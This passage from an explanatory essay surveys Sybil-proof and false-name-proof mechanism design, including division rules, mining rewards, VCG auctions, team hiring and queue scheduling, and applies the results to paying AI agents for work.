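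Two well-known alternatives to proportional division can be gamed, one by splitting claims and the other by merging them. Constrained equal awards gives all creditors the same amount, up to the size of their claims. Constrained equal losses makes all creditors lose the same amount, but no payment falls below zero. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) compares them on an estate of 2. When two creditors claim 2 each, both rules pay 1 to each. If one creditor splits their claim into two claims of 1, equal awards pays 2/3 on each of the three claims, so the splitter collects 4/3. Equal losses pays 4/3 on the claim of 2 and 1/3 on each claim of 1, so two creditors with claims of 1 would raise their combined payment from 2/3 to 1 by merging. The paper describes a continuous family of rules that runs from equal awards to equal losses, with proportional division in between, and proves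 that only the proportional rule deters both splitting and merging.

Owners can sometimes manipulate a division without opening or closing any accounts. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) gives the example of claims of 1, 3 and 3 on an estate of 6. Equal awards pays 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and each creditor receives 2. The first two creditors together receive 4 instead of 3.5 and can share the gain. Under proportional division they would gain nothing from the transfer, because a group's total payment depends only on its total claim.

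Ju and colleagues also allow several measures of contribution, which is useful when agents do different kinds of work. A payer could set aside $80 of a pool for labels and $40 for bug reports, and divide each part proportionally. The split may depend on the total number of labels and the total number of reports. But a bonus for agents that do both kinds of work would make manipulation possible again, because two specialists could swap some of their output to qualify.

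### Drawing one winner

The analysis so far assumes that participants care only about their average reward. But Bitcoin pays the whole reward for each block to one miner, and most people would rather have a steady income than a rare jackpot. Chen and colleagues proved that if miners are risk-averse in this sense and one miner takes the whole reward, the only symmetric rule that is both Sybil-proof and weakly collusion-proof is one that never pays anyone.

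To see why, suppose the prize is $100 and an owner's satisfaction is the square root of the money received. Two owners with equal hash rates each have a 10% chance of winning, so each expects a satisfaction of 0.1 × √100, or 1. If they merge, keep a combined 20% chance and share the prize equally, each expects 0.2 × √50, or about 1.41. To make merging unattractive, the rule would have to cut the merged identity's chance to about 14%. But then a single owner with the same combined hash rate would split into two identities and get back to 20%.

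In practice, most miners merge by joining mining pools, which combine their members' computing power and share the rewards. A small miner working alone might wait twenty years on average for a first reward. The largest pool had about 20% of Bitcoin's total hash rate in 2019.

Paying every contributor a fraction of the reward, instead of drawing a winner, solves this problem. Owners then face no gamble, so their attitude to risk no longer matters, and the proportional rule again has all five properties. Bitcoin could still pick one miner at random to add the block, because choosing who adds it and paying for the work are separate decisions.

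A payer who awards one prize to a randomly chosen AI agent, with better odds for agents that did more work, should expect the same pressure to merge. That pressure is probably weaker for a firm whose agents enter thousands of draws, because its wins and losses largely average out. Individuals with one or two agents have more to gain from joining a larger group.

### When the payer can only count heads

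Some payers cannot measure work at all, or want to pay everyone something for taking part. They may divide half the pool equally and half by output. Ju and colleagues show that such a mixture resists any shifting of work among a fixed list of participants. An owner can still gain by opening new accounts. In the $120 pool of four owners with equal output, each earns $15 from the equal half and $15 from the proportional half. An owner who opens two more accounts receives $30 from the equal half, and so $45 in total. That is a gain of $15, half of what the owner would gain if the whole pool were divided equally.

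Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, asked how much a payer can distribute by headcount if identities are free and nobody should gain from a second one. Let *R* be the sum available and *v*(*n*) the payment to each identity when *n* take part. An owner who faces *y* other identities earns *v*(*y* + 1) with one identity and 2*v*(*y* + 2) with two. A second identity therefore brings no gain if

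*v*(*y* + 1) ≥ 2*v*(*y* + 2).

The payment to each participant must fall by at least half whenever another joins. A lone participant can receive at most *R*, so two can receive at most *R*/2 each, three at most *R*/4 each, and *n* at most *R*/2ⁿ⁻¹ each. The payer can therefore distribute at most *nR*/2ⁿ⁻¹ in total.

A rule that pays exactly *R*/2ⁿ⁻¹ per head also deters larger numbers of false identities. An owner with *k* identities earns *k*/2ᵏ⁻¹ times as much as with one, which is 3/4 for three identities and 1/2 for four. No symmetric false-name-proof rule pays more, whatever the number of participants. With $120 available, the payments are:

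| Identities | Payment to each | Total paid | Share of the $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $120 | 100% |
| 2 | $60 | $120 | 100% |
| 3 | $30 | $90 | 75% |
| 5 | $7.50 | $37.50 | 31% |
| 10 | $0.23 | $2.34 | 2% |

Ordinary equal division would pay ten participants $12 each. The best rule that is safe against free identities pays them 23 cents.

The rule has two further weaknesses. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna describe using one identity as strictly dominant, but by their own formula a second free identity breaks even. Suppose four owners earn $15 each and one of them opens another account. All five accounts now receive $7.50, so that owner still has $15 while the other three have lost half their pay. An owner who wants to hurt competitors can do it for nothing. The payer could prevent this by reducing the payment per head by slightly more than half for each arrival, or by putting any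 small charge on new identities. (A larger charge would change the calculation altogether.)

The payer also has an incentive to cheat if it keeps whatever the rule does not distribute, because it can save money by registering false participants. Adding one invented agent to four real ones would cut the payer's bill from $60 to $30. Owners would have good reason to distrust the headcount unless the undistributed money went to someone other than the payer.

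These results weigh against giving every agent an equal grant, such as an equal share of a platform's fixed fund of computing credits. If Moltbook had divided such a fund among its registered agents, the researcher who opened more than 400,000 accounts there could have collected over a quarter of it. Smaller grants don't solve the problem, because when identities are free, a safe grant has to be almost worthless once there are more than a handful of agents. The same bound applies when participants divide a good whose parts they value differently. No truthful, Sybil-proof method can guarantee each of *n* participants more than 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the good by their own valuation.

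Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that a payer can distribute nearly the whole sum if all participants know exactly how many are taking part. Participants put up units of something valuable, and the payer pays a flat amount per unit until the total nears a limit, then cuts payments steeply to zero. People who know how many others are taking part will stop just short of the limit. As Mazorra Roig and Della Penna acknowledge, participants in open online systems rarely know this number.

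### Measuring what AI agents contribute

Dividing the sum in proportion to work avoids having to count contributors, but the payer needs a reliable measure of work. Computing power is unusually easy to measure. A solution to the mining puzzle contains the miner's public key and depends on the current state of the ledger, so nobody can resubmit an old solution or claim someone else's. Finding a solution takes a known number of guesses on average, and checking one is almost instant.

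Chen and colleagues propose a protocol that estimates miners' hash rates by having them also submit solutions to an easier version of the puzzle. If that version is 1,024 times easier, miners find about 1,024 partial solutions for each full one, and a miner with a quarter of the computing power finds about 256 of them, give or take about 14. Counting partial solutions therefore gives a good estimate of each miner's share of the computing power.

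Most work by AI agents lacks these features. Copying work raises an owner's payment here, as it does under a flat rate. If one of the four owners submits each of its 200 labels twice, the payer counts 400 labels out of 1,000, and the owner's payment rises from $30 to $48. Labels also vary in difficulty, so an owner can raise its count by choosing the easy images. The payer could check a random sample of each owner's labels, much as partial solutions sample a miner's guesses, but it would need correct answers for the sample. When several agents build one thing together, there may be no separate units to count, and the payer has to estimate what each agent added, as with Shapley shares.

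Often the payer cannot verify what the owners say they did. If claims are free to make, everyone will claim as much as possible. Zumer and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ashlagi and others for the case where all claimants face the same upper limit. Under any rule that pays out the whole sum, treats equal claims equally and never pays a smaller claim more than a larger one, each claimant ends up with an equal share, or with the limit if that is lower. A pool based on unchecked claims is therefore split equally among claimants, which makes false accounts profitable again.

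Requiring evidence makes false claims expensive, but it also adds a cost to honest ones. Suppose owners claim $1,200 in total from a pool of $120, and one of them honestly claims $40 for work worth that amount. Proportional division pays that owner $4. If gathering evidence costs 15 cents for every dollar claimed, supporting the claim costs $6, so the owner does better to claim nothing.

False claims can be more profitable when the other owners claim less. If the others claim $110 in total, an owner with a true claim of $20 can raise its payment from $18.46 to $32 by claiming $40. A penalty of 50 cents per false dollar would cost this owner $10, so it would still gain $3.54 by lying. Zumer and colleagues prove that proportional division makes honest claims optimal in every case only if true claims cost nothing to support and false claims cost at least a dollar per false dollar.

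Another rule tolerates some cost of honest proof. With *N* claimants, it makes honesty optimal if true claims cost at most 1/*N* per dollar and false claims cost at least 1 − 1/*N* per dollar, the widest range that any reasonably smooth rule allows. For two claimants, it matches a division rule recorded in the Talmud. But the rule rewards merging. If one owner claims $100 and two others claim $50 each from a pool of $100, the two smaller owners receive $16.67 each, but they would receive $50 between them if they submitted a joint claim for $100.

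A payer that wants to keep proportional division can check claims itself, so that honest owners bear no cost. If it checks only one claim in ten, it would have to charge about ten dollars for each false dollar it finds. It would need a deposit to collect that much, since an owner with free identities can abandon an account that owes money.

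## Buying work by auction

A payer who sets a fee or a pool must choose the amount before knowing what the work costs. In an auction, the agents state their costs instead. The price one agent gets then depends on the other bids, several of which may come from that agent's owner.

The best-known efficient auction is the VCG mechanism, which combines ideas that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves published between 1961 and 1973. An auctioneer with goods to sell uses it as follows:

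1. Participants report what each good, and each combination of goods, is worth to them.
2. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value.
3. Each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the others. This is the highest total value the others could have had without it, minus the value they have with it.

When a single good is sold, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A payer buying work applies the same procedure to costs. It chooses the cheapest set of agents that can finish the job, then pays each one the lowest cost of doing the job without that agent, minus the other chosen agents' bids. For a single task, the lowest bidder gets the job and receives the second-lowest bid.

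Under VCG, a participant with one identity has no reason to misreport. Its profit equals its own true value for the chosen allocation plus the others' reported values, minus an amount that depends only on the others' bids. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, so an honest report leads it to choose the one that maximises the participant's profit. VCG is therefore strategy-proof, and it is efficient when everyone bids honestly.

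### Splitting a bid

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) shows how a bidder can lower the price it pays by using a second identity. In its example, bidder 1 values either of two goods at $7 and the pair at $14. Bidder 2 wants only the pair and values it at $12. If bidder 1 uses one identity, it wins both goods and pays $12, the value bidder 2 loses by not getting them.

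If bidder 1 instead uses two identities, each bidding $7 for a different good, the pair costs $10. Without the first identity, bidder 2 would win both goods, and the total reported value to the other bidders would be $12. With it, that total is $7, the second identity's bid. The first identity therefore pays the $5 difference, and so does the second by the same calculation. Exaggerating the bids lowers the price further. If each identity bids $12, each pays $12 − $12 = $0, so bidder 1 gets both goods for free.

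Unlike in this example, bidding under false identities can also keep goods from the bidder who values them most. *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) describes a case where one company values two broadband licences at $8 billion together, but only $1 billion each separately. A second company values either licence, or both, at $4 billion, so it wins nothing if it bids honestly. But if it bids $8 billion for each licence under a separate identity, it wins both and pays $1 billion for each. Its profit is $2 billion, while the total value falls from $8 billion to $4 billion.

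When the auctioneer is buying, splitting raises the payment. Suppose a task costs one agent $6 and the next best offer is $10. VCG pays the agent $10. Now suppose the agent presents the task as *k* parts, all of them necessary, and bids for each part under a different identity. The parts cost *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ, which add up to $6. If any one part were missing, the rest would be useless and the payer would have to accept the $10 offer. The other parts cost 6 − *c*ᵢ, so the identity offering part *i* receives

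10 − (6 − *c*ᵢ) = 4 + *c*ᵢ.

The payments for all *k* parts add up to 6 + 4*k* dollars, so the agent receives $10 for the whole task, $14 for two parts, $18 for three and $46 for ten. Each identity collects the full $4 that the payer saves by not taking the other offer. The total doesn't depend on how the agent divides the cost among the parts.

An owner who controls all the parts can earn even more by bidding below cost. If the owner bids zero for every part, each identity receives $10, so two parts earn $20 and three earn $30. The payer could refuse to pay more than $10 in total, but VCG's guarantees would then fail for honest teams. For example, if the payer offered $5 each to two separate specialists with costs of $5.50 and $3, the first would turn down the job, even though the pair could do it for $1.50 less than anyone else.

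### Why no efficient auction is safe

VCG is not unusual in this respect. As mentioned earlier, Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction for bundles of goods is always efficient. Their proof assumes that such an auction exists and derives a contradiction. With the numbers from the first example, it goes like this:

1. Three owners bid for goods A and B. The first wants only A, at $7, the second wants only B, at $7, and the third wants the pair, at $12. Efficiency requires the auctioneer to sell A and B separately, because $14 is more than $12. If the first owner valued A at just $5.01, it would still have to win, because $12.01 is also more than $12. The price could then be no more than $5.01, or the owner would stay away. An owner who values A at $7 can always claim to value it at $5.01, so if honesty is optimal, this owner also pays at most $5.01. The same argument applies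 to B.
2. One owner values each good at $7 and the pair at $14, and faces only the $12 bidder. Efficiency gives this owner both goods. With two identities it could recreate step 1 and pay at most $10.02. A false-name-proof auction therefore cannot charge it more than $10.02 under one identity.
3. Another owner values each good at $5.50 and the pair at $11, and also faces the $12 bidder. Efficiency now gives the pair to the $12 bidder. But this owner can claim the values in step 2, win both goods for at most $10.02, and make a profit of at least 98 cents. Honesty is not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

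Step 1 depends on the owner being free not to take part. Lesca, Todo and Yokoo (2014), in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice*, removed that freedom and designed two mechanisms that are efficient and false-name-proof. The mechanisms are meant for groups whose members must accept a collective decision, such as the developers of an open-source program choosing its next feature. They are unlikely to help a payer whose agents can decline a job.

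### When VCG is safe

In the first example, bidder 2 alone gets $12 of value from the two goods. Adding one identity that bids $7 for one good leaves the best total value at $12, but adding a second one raises it to $14. The second identity therefore contributes $2 more than the first, which is the amount the owner saves by splitting.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that VCG is false-name-proof if newcomers never add more to a large group of bidders than they would to a smaller group within it. Let *U*(*Y*) be the best total value when the bidders in *Y* take part. The condition is that, whenever *Z* contains *Y*, and for any newcomers *W*,

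*U*(*Z* ∪ *W*) − *U*(*Z*) ≤ *U*(*Y* ∪ *W*) − *U*(*Y*).

Economists call such a surplus concave over bidders. The condition must hold for all bids the auctioneer accepts, including dishonest ones.

It does hold when every bidder treats the goods as gross substitutes, meaning that a bidder never drops a good whose price has stayed the same because other prices rose. Identical units satisfy this if each additional unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

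A valuation is submodular if a good never adds more value to a large bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2006) proved in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* that a bidder cannot gain by using false names under VCG if the combined valuation of all the other bidders is submodular. It is not enough for each bidder's own valuation to be submodular, because they also gave an example where this holds but the combined valuation is not submodular, and a bidder gains by using false names.

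Bidders who can withdraw their bids are harder to guard against. Guo and Conitzer, in *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012), consider an owner who enters huge bids for goods it does not want to lower the price of those it does, then cancels the huge bids. Suppose an owner wants only good A, at $7, and a rival offers $12 for goods A and B together. If the owner also bids $100 for B under a false identity, the price of A falls to zero. The false identity owes $5 for B, but the owner can abandon that identity unless the auctioneer holds a deposit.

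Flashbots, a research organisation that works on blockchain markets, believes that researchers have worked out when VCG resists false names in auctions of separate goods. Its research note *VCG and Sybils* lists divisible goods and public goods among the cases that are still open. Computing time might be one of these cases, because a seller can divide it very finely.

### Tasks that need each other

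Tasks that complement each other fail the concavity condition. In the $6 task, the payer saves nothing if only some of the parts are available, because it still needs the $10 offer. Adding the last part saves the full $4. Much of agents' work has this structure. For example, a program is of little use until all its parts are written and work together.

An agent gains nothing by bidding under several identities if other agents compete for each part of the job. Suppose a job has two parts, one agent can do each part for $3, and other agents offer to do either part for $5. A VCG auction pays the first agent $10 whether it uses one identity or two. But the payer has to fix the list of parts. If the agent can present the first part as two necessary halves and bid for each under a separate identity, it receives $7 for that part instead of $5.

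Where no such competition exists, a simple precaution is to accept bids only for the complete job and pay the winner the second-lowest bid. The agent with costs of $6 then receives $10 however many sub-agents it uses, and adding another bid of its own can only lower the price. Specialists who can each do part of the job can still bid jointly, but they must first find one another and agree on shares. This rule does not stop agents from raising the price by merging. If those that would have bid $6 and $10 submit one bid, the payer pays what would have been the third-lowest bid.

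### Hiring a team

*False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues, 2011) studies a payer who knows which sets of agents could do a job and wants to choose one set to hire. The standard case is a path auction, where agents own the links of a network and the payer buys a route between two points. A workflow whose steps belong to different agents has the same structure.

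An agent that owns several links can submit bids for them under different identities. If the payer does not know the true network, an agent with one link can present it as several in a row, as the agent with the $6 task did. Du, Sami and Shi had already proved that no path auction is both efficient and false-name-proof when agents may own several links. If bids don't carry the owner's name, a path auction cannot even be strategy-proof.

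Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues first propose a penalty that doubles with each extra identity. The payer adds up a team's bids, doubles the total once for each member after the first, and hires the team with the lowest result. Each member receives the highest bid with which it would still have won. An agent that presents the $6 task whole beats the $10 offer and earns $10, but if it splits the task into two parts, its bids count as $12 and it loses. An agent with lower costs could still win after splitting, but it could receive at most $10 in total for two parts ($5 each) or $7.50 for three ($2.50 each). The maximum payment per part halves with each added identity, as it did in the safe payments by headcount.

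The penalty also applies to genuine teams. If ten specialists could do a job for $1 in total, their bid would count as $512. A single agent that bid $500 would win the job and receive $512.

To measure overpayment in general, the paper uses a benchmark that extends the second-lowest cost to teams. With *n* agents, this mechanism pays at most 2ⁿ times the benchmark. That is a very weak guarantee, but the paper proves that the worst case grows in proportion to 2ⁿ for every false-name-proof mechanism that always hires a team. The doubling rule is also safe only if each agent actually owns only one link. Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues left open whether any mechanism that always hires a team can withstand owners of several links.

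Their second mechanism can withstand such owners, but it sometimes hires nobody. The payer sets a reserve cost *r* in advance. A natural choice is the cost of doing the job without the auction. The payer then adds a penalty of (1 − 2¹⁻ʷ)*r* to each team's bids, where *w* is the number of identities in the team. The penalty is zero for one identity, half of *r* for two and three quarters of *r* for three. The payer hires the team with the lowest adjusted cost, unless that cost is above *r*. Each member again receives the highest bid with which it would have won.

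Suppose an agent can do both steps of a job for $1 each, a rival asks $8 for the whole job, and the reserve is $10. If the agent bids under one identity, it receives $8. If it bids under two, the penalty is $5, so its adjusted cost is $7 and it still wins. Each identity then receives $8 − ($1 + $5) = $2, for a total of $4. VCG would have paid the two identities a total of $14.

Total payments under this mechanism never exceed the reserve. But this cap also means that a genuine team of three wins only if its costs are at most a quarter of the reserve, and a team of five only if its costs are at most a sixteenth.

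Iwasaki, Kempe and colleagues simulated path auctions on random networks of 40 points and 200 links, assuming that nobody used false names. Their mechanism's surplus, the reserve minus the cost of the chosen links, averaged around 80% of VCG's with the same reserve and was never much below 60%. Its payments were lower than VCG's when the reserve was low. As the reserve rose, VCG's payments levelled off but their mechanism's kept rising, so a payer who set the reserve too high would lose much of the benefit. Real workflows often involve more steps than the short routes in these networks, which would make the penalties harsher.

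### Auctions that resist false names

Other constructions come from auctions that sell goods. In most of them, the auctioneer sets each identity's price for every bundle using only the other identities' bids, then gives the identity the bundle that leaves it the largest surplus. An identity cannot lower its prices by changing its own bid, so the auction is strategy-proof, provided the prices never lead two identities to take the same good. To make the auction false-name-proof, the designer must also ensure that buying a set of goods under several identities never costs less than buying the same set under one.

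The simplest way is to sell everything as one bundle in a second-price auction. This is called the Set mechanism. In the first example, bidder 1 pays $12 for the pair and gains nothing from a second identity, because a single identity has to win everything.

The Minimal Bundle mechanism allows smaller sales. It considers a bundle only if removing any good would lower the bundle's value to the bidder. A bidder wins such a bundle if its bid is higher than every rival bid on an overlapping bundle, and it pays the highest of those rival bids. Two identities that wanted one good each would both have to beat bidder 2's $12, and would pay $24 in total.

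The Leveled Division Set mechanism uses preset bundles and reserve prices. With two goods and a reserve of *r* for each, the auctioneer sells the pair together if anyone bids at least 2*r* for it, and otherwise sells the goods separately for at least *r* each. If *r* is $6.50, bidder 1 pays $13 for the pair whether it uses one identity or buys each good for $6.50 under a separate identity. But if the only bid were bidder 2's $12 for the pair, the auctioneer would sell nothing, because the bid is below the $13 reserve.

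*Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* (Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) presents an auction with a reserve price that adapts to the bids. To set the reserve price, the auctioneer finds the highest bid for each single good, takes the second-highest of these, and doubles it. If the best bid for the bundle of all the goods is below the reserve price, the auctioneer sells the two most valued goods separately, and each winner pays at least half the bundle bid. Otherwise the highest bidder for the bundle wins it, unless someone bids more than that for one good, in which case the auctioneer sells only that good.

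Suppose bidder 1 values the pair of goods at $14, wants neither good alone, and bids $7 for each under two identities. Twice $7 is more than bidder 2's bid of $12, so the two identities win. They pay $6 each, for a total of $12, which is what bidder 1 would pay under one identity. This auction is false-name-proof only for single-minded bidders, who each want one particular bundle, and it never has more than two winners.

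A designer can test such auctions without working out prices. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) proved that suitable prices exist if and only if the rule for allocating goods satisfies two conditions. The first is weak monotonicity, which earlier work had shown to be the condition for strategy-proofness. If a bidder changes its report and gets a different bundle, the value of the new bundle minus the value of the old bundle must be at least as high under the new report as under the old report.

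The second condition, sub-additivity, is roughly that the lowest value at which one identity can win a bundle must not exceed the sum of the lowest values at which several identities can win the pieces. An efficient rule fails this in the first example, because one identity needs a value of $12 to win the pair, while two identities that each bid $7 could each have won with $5, which sums to only $10. The condition resembles the split test for fees, with the inequality reversed because the owner now pays.

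An owner can also use identities that win nothing, which designers had overlooked. Todo and colleagues found that two published auctions that researchers had believed to be false-name-proof are not. In one of them, an owner who values a single good at $9 loses to a rival who offers $10 for a pair. If the owner adds a decoy identity that bids just under $5 for the other good, the decoy wins nothing, but the owner gets its good for about $5. AI agents can easily try many combinations of bids, so a designer should test for decoys as well as for bids divided among identities.

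### The price of resistance

Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues proved a limit on false-name-proof auctions, in which bidders cannot gain by using several identities. With *m* different goods, such an auction can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best total value, which is two thirds for two goods and one fifth for nine.

The bound applies to auctions that involve no chance, never make an honest bidder worse off, and treat all bidders alike and all goods alike. It also needs an assumption about irrelevant goods. If one bidder wins everything and the auctioneer adds a good that only this bidder wants, the bidder must still win everything if its bid is large enough. The paper describes this condition as mild and satisfied by all existing false-name-proof auctions, but proving the bound without it remains a goal.

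In the worst case for nine goods, one bidder offers $100 for all nine, another offers just under $100 for the first good, and eight others each offer just under $50 for a different one of the remaining goods. Selling the goods separately would achieve almost $500, but a false-name-proof auction has to give everything to the bidder who wants all nine or risk having no worst-case guarantee.

An example with two goods shows why. Suppose one bidder offers $100 for the pair, another offers $99 for the first good and a third offers $49 for the second, and the auctioneer sells the second good to the $49 bidder. That bidder pays at most $49, and would pay no more if it valued the good at $99. Because the auction treats goods alike, a $99 bidder for the first good would also pay at most $49. Now suppose an owner wants only the first good, values it at $99 and faces only the $100 bidder. The owner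 should lose, because $100 beats $99 when one good is for sale, and adding a second good that only the $100 bidder wants doesn't change that. But if the owner bids $99 for each good under two identities, it wins both for at most $98 and makes a profit.

The existing auctions compare with the bound as follows:

| Auction | Guaranteed share of the best value | With nine goods |
|---|---|---|
| Set | 1/*m* | 11% |
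| Minimal Bundle, single-minded bidders | 1/*m* | 11% |
| Minimal Bundle, any bidders | 0 | 0% |
| Leveled Division Set, with a reserve above zero | 0 | 0% |
| Adaptive reserve price, single-minded bidders | 2/(*m* + 1) | 20% |

For bidders who are not single-minded, the best known guarantee was 1/*m*, still below the upper limit of 2/(*m* + 1). These are worst cases, and an auction may do much better on ordinary bids. For example, a reserve price just below what most bidders would pay loses little, even though the auction as a whole has no worst-case guarantee.

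### Tolerating false names

Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta argue that an auctioneer who wants high total value should keep VCG and tolerate false names. Their guarantee depends on how strongly the goods complement each other. They call a valuation α near-submodular if a good never adds more than α times as much value to a bundle as it adds to a smaller bundle inside it. For the company that valued two licences at $1 billion each and $8 billion together, the first licence adds $1 billion and the second adds $7 billion, so α is 7.

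VCG provably achieves at least 1/(1 + α) of the best total value in any Nash equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing only its own strategy. One version of this result lets every bidder use false names, but requires all bids and true valuations to be α near-submodular and nobody to bid in a way that could lead to a loss. Another version drops these limits on bids, but allows only one owner to use false names and assumes everyone else bids honestly.

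Without complementarities, α is 1 and VCG guarantees half the best value, however many goods there are. VCG's guarantee exceeds 2/(*m* + 1) whenever α is less than (*m* − 1)/2, which is 4 for nine goods. This comparison slightly favours VCG, because the 2/(*m* + 1) limit covers all valuations, including extreme ones. But Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta point out that the false-name-proof auctions known when they wrote can fall to 1/*m* of the best value even without complementarities.

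The argument is probably sound for a government that sells spectrum and cares mainly about who gets it, but it is much weaker for a payer who buys work from AI agents. If a job is worthless until every part is finished, α has no upper limit and the guarantee no longer holds. The result also covers only total value, not who pays. In the $6 task example, the cheapest agent does the work however many parts it invents, so the outcome is perfectly efficient, but the payer's bill rises by $4 with every part. A payer with a budget would do better to buy the whole job from one identity, or to check identities.

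*On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) also finds that false names can be tolerable, in this case for shared projects that can exclude people who don't contribute. It studies a mechanism that divides a project's cost among participants and is not Sybil-proof. But when costs rise more slowly as more people join, the paper proves that the mechanism is "Sybil welfare invariant", meaning that false names can be profitable without reducing the welfare it guarantees.

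### Auctions for a single good

When only one good is for sale, VCG is a second-price auction, and false names are harmless. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) proves that the second-price auction, with ties broken at random, is the only rule that always allocates the good, treats bidders alike, charges nothing to a bidder who places no value on the good, makes honest bids optimal, and leaves no reason to add an identity. The result also covers more elaborate procedures, such as bidding in several rounds, if they give each bidder one strategy that is best whatever the others do.

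A payer could instead use a lottery, for instance to give newer agents a chance at a job, but lotteries reward extra identities. In an even draw among acceptable bids, each extra identity is another ticket. A weighted draw that favours the best bid without guaranteeing that it wins fails too. Suppose one bidder values the good at $10, many others value it at $6, and the $10 bidder always has at least a 20% chance of losing. With *n* − 1 rivals, an extra identity that bids $6 gets at least 1/*n* of that 20%. The bidder gains $4 for each unit of probability, so the extra identity adds at least 80/*n* cents to its expected profit. To deter this for any number of rivals, the rule must raise the bidder's profit by at least 80/*n* cents when the number of rivals falls from *n* to *n* − 1. But 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the bidder's profit against a single rival would have to be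 infinite.

Pan and colleagues found a lottery that works under a weaker standard, where bidders know how values are distributed and expect everyone else to be honest. The auctioneer sets a ticket price that rises with the number of bids. If at least two bids reach it, one of those bidders wins at random and pays the ticket price. Otherwise the auctioneer runs a second-price auction. Adding an identity raises the ticket price, which cancels the benefit of an extra chance to win. With many bidders whose values are spread evenly over a range, the lottery takes place about 26% of the time, and bidders expect to do at least as well as in a second-price auction. These assumptions may not hold in an open market for AI agents, where owners have good reason to suspect that some other bids are false.

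## Sharing a queue for a common machine

AI agents also compete for computing time, and an agent can shorten its wait by splitting a job. Suppose a firm has one machine that runs one job at a time. All the owners submit their jobs at the same time, and each loses the same amount from an hour's delay. The operator can see each job's length but not its owner. Hervé Moulin analysed this model in *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* (2007).

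An operator who wants to minimise total waiting runs the shortest job first. If owner A has a four-hour job and owner B a three-hour job, B finishes at hour 3 and A at hour 7, for a combined wait of 10 hours. Running A's job first would raise that to 11. But A can split its job into two two-hour jobs. Both then run before B's, so A finishes at hour 4 and B at hour 7.

Running the longest job first would remove A's reason to split, but it rewards merging. Two owners who each have a two-hour job would finish at hours 5 and 7, after B. If they combine their jobs into a single four-hour job, it runs first and both have their results by hour 4. Moulin (2008) found in *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* that every rule that doesn't use randomness is open to splitting, merging or both.

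### Paying for a place in the queue

The operator could keep running the shortest job first and make owners who go early compensate those who go later. In *Stability and fairness in sequencing games*, Banerjee (2023) derives two such payment rules from the Shapley value, which is an owner's average effect on total cost over all orders in which the owners could join.

Suppose an hour's wait costs $1. Under the first rule, each owner pays everyone served later half the cost of the delay it causes them. B therefore pays A $1.50, and A's total cost falls from $7 to $5.50. If A splits its job into two-hour halves, it finishes at hour 4 but pays B $1 for each half, so its total cost is $6 and it no longer gains by splitting.

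Splitting does lower A's cost if A's job is longer. With one eight-hour job, A finishes at hour 11 and receives $1.50, so its cost is $9.50. If A submits two four-hour jobs instead, they still run after B's and A still finishes at hour 11, but B compensates A twice for the same delay, at $1.50 per job, and A's cost falls to $8.

The second rule sets the payment at half the length of the later job. A now receives $4 for its eight-hour job, or $2 for each half, and gains nothing by splitting. This rule is split-proof, but it rewards merging. Two owners with one-hour jobs ahead of a ten-hour job each pay that job's owner $5. If they merge their jobs, they pay $5 in total, and the only drawback is that one of them waits an extra hour.

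Moulin's 2007 paper proves that no scheme of cash transfers in this model is both split-proof and merge-proof. The reason is easiest to see if each pair of jobs settles separately, with the shorter job paying the longer one an amount that depends only on their two lengths:

1. An owner's long job runs after a short one. If the owner cuts it into halves that are still longer than the short job, it finishes at the same time but collects two payments. To deter this, the payment must at least double when the longer job doubles in length.
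2. Two owners with equally short jobs run ahead of many long ones. If they merge, they make one payment to each long job instead of two. One of them also waits a little longer, but this cost stays the same however many long jobs there are. To deter merging, the payment must at least double when the shorter job doubles in length.
3. Doubling both lengths must therefore at least quadruple the payment. In the other direction, halving both lengths cuts the payment to a quarter or less, but only halves the waiting time at stake. For short enough jobs, the payments are too small to matter, and A can again gain by splitting its job to get ahead of B.

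Owners can also transfer part of a job to someone else's name without merging completely. Moulin proved that cash payments cannot deter all such transfers among three or more owners, but can deter those between two. The payment schemes that deter two-owner transfers essentially form a one-dimensional family, which includes one merge-proof method and one split-proof method.

Split-proofness is more demanding than merge-proofness because it conflicts with several simple tests of fairness that merge-proof rules can pass. The second payment rule, for example, can produce odd results. When the jobs take two, two and three hours, the owner of the longest job bears a total cost of $4, while the other two owners bear $4.50 each.

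### Drawing the order by lot

Moulin's 2008 paper avoids the conflict by making the order random. Its Proportional rule draws the job to be served last, with probabilities proportional to length, and then repeats the draw among the remaining jobs. The rule uses no payments, and owners who care only about their expected wait gain nothing by splitting or merging jobs.

*Scheduling theory prevails against powerful selfish clients* (2017) analyses the same rule and gives an equivalent description. Each job gets one ticket for every hour of its length. The operator shuffles all the tickets and runs the jobs in the order in which their last tickets appear. A has four of the seven tickets, so its job runs last with probability 4/7. On average A finishes at

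4 + 3 × 4/7 ≈ 5.7 hours.

If A submits two two-hour jobs instead, it still has four tickets in total. With probability 4/7, the last ticket is one of A's, and A finishes at hour 7. Otherwise both of A's jobs run before B's, and A finishes at hour 4. A's average finishing time is the same as before.

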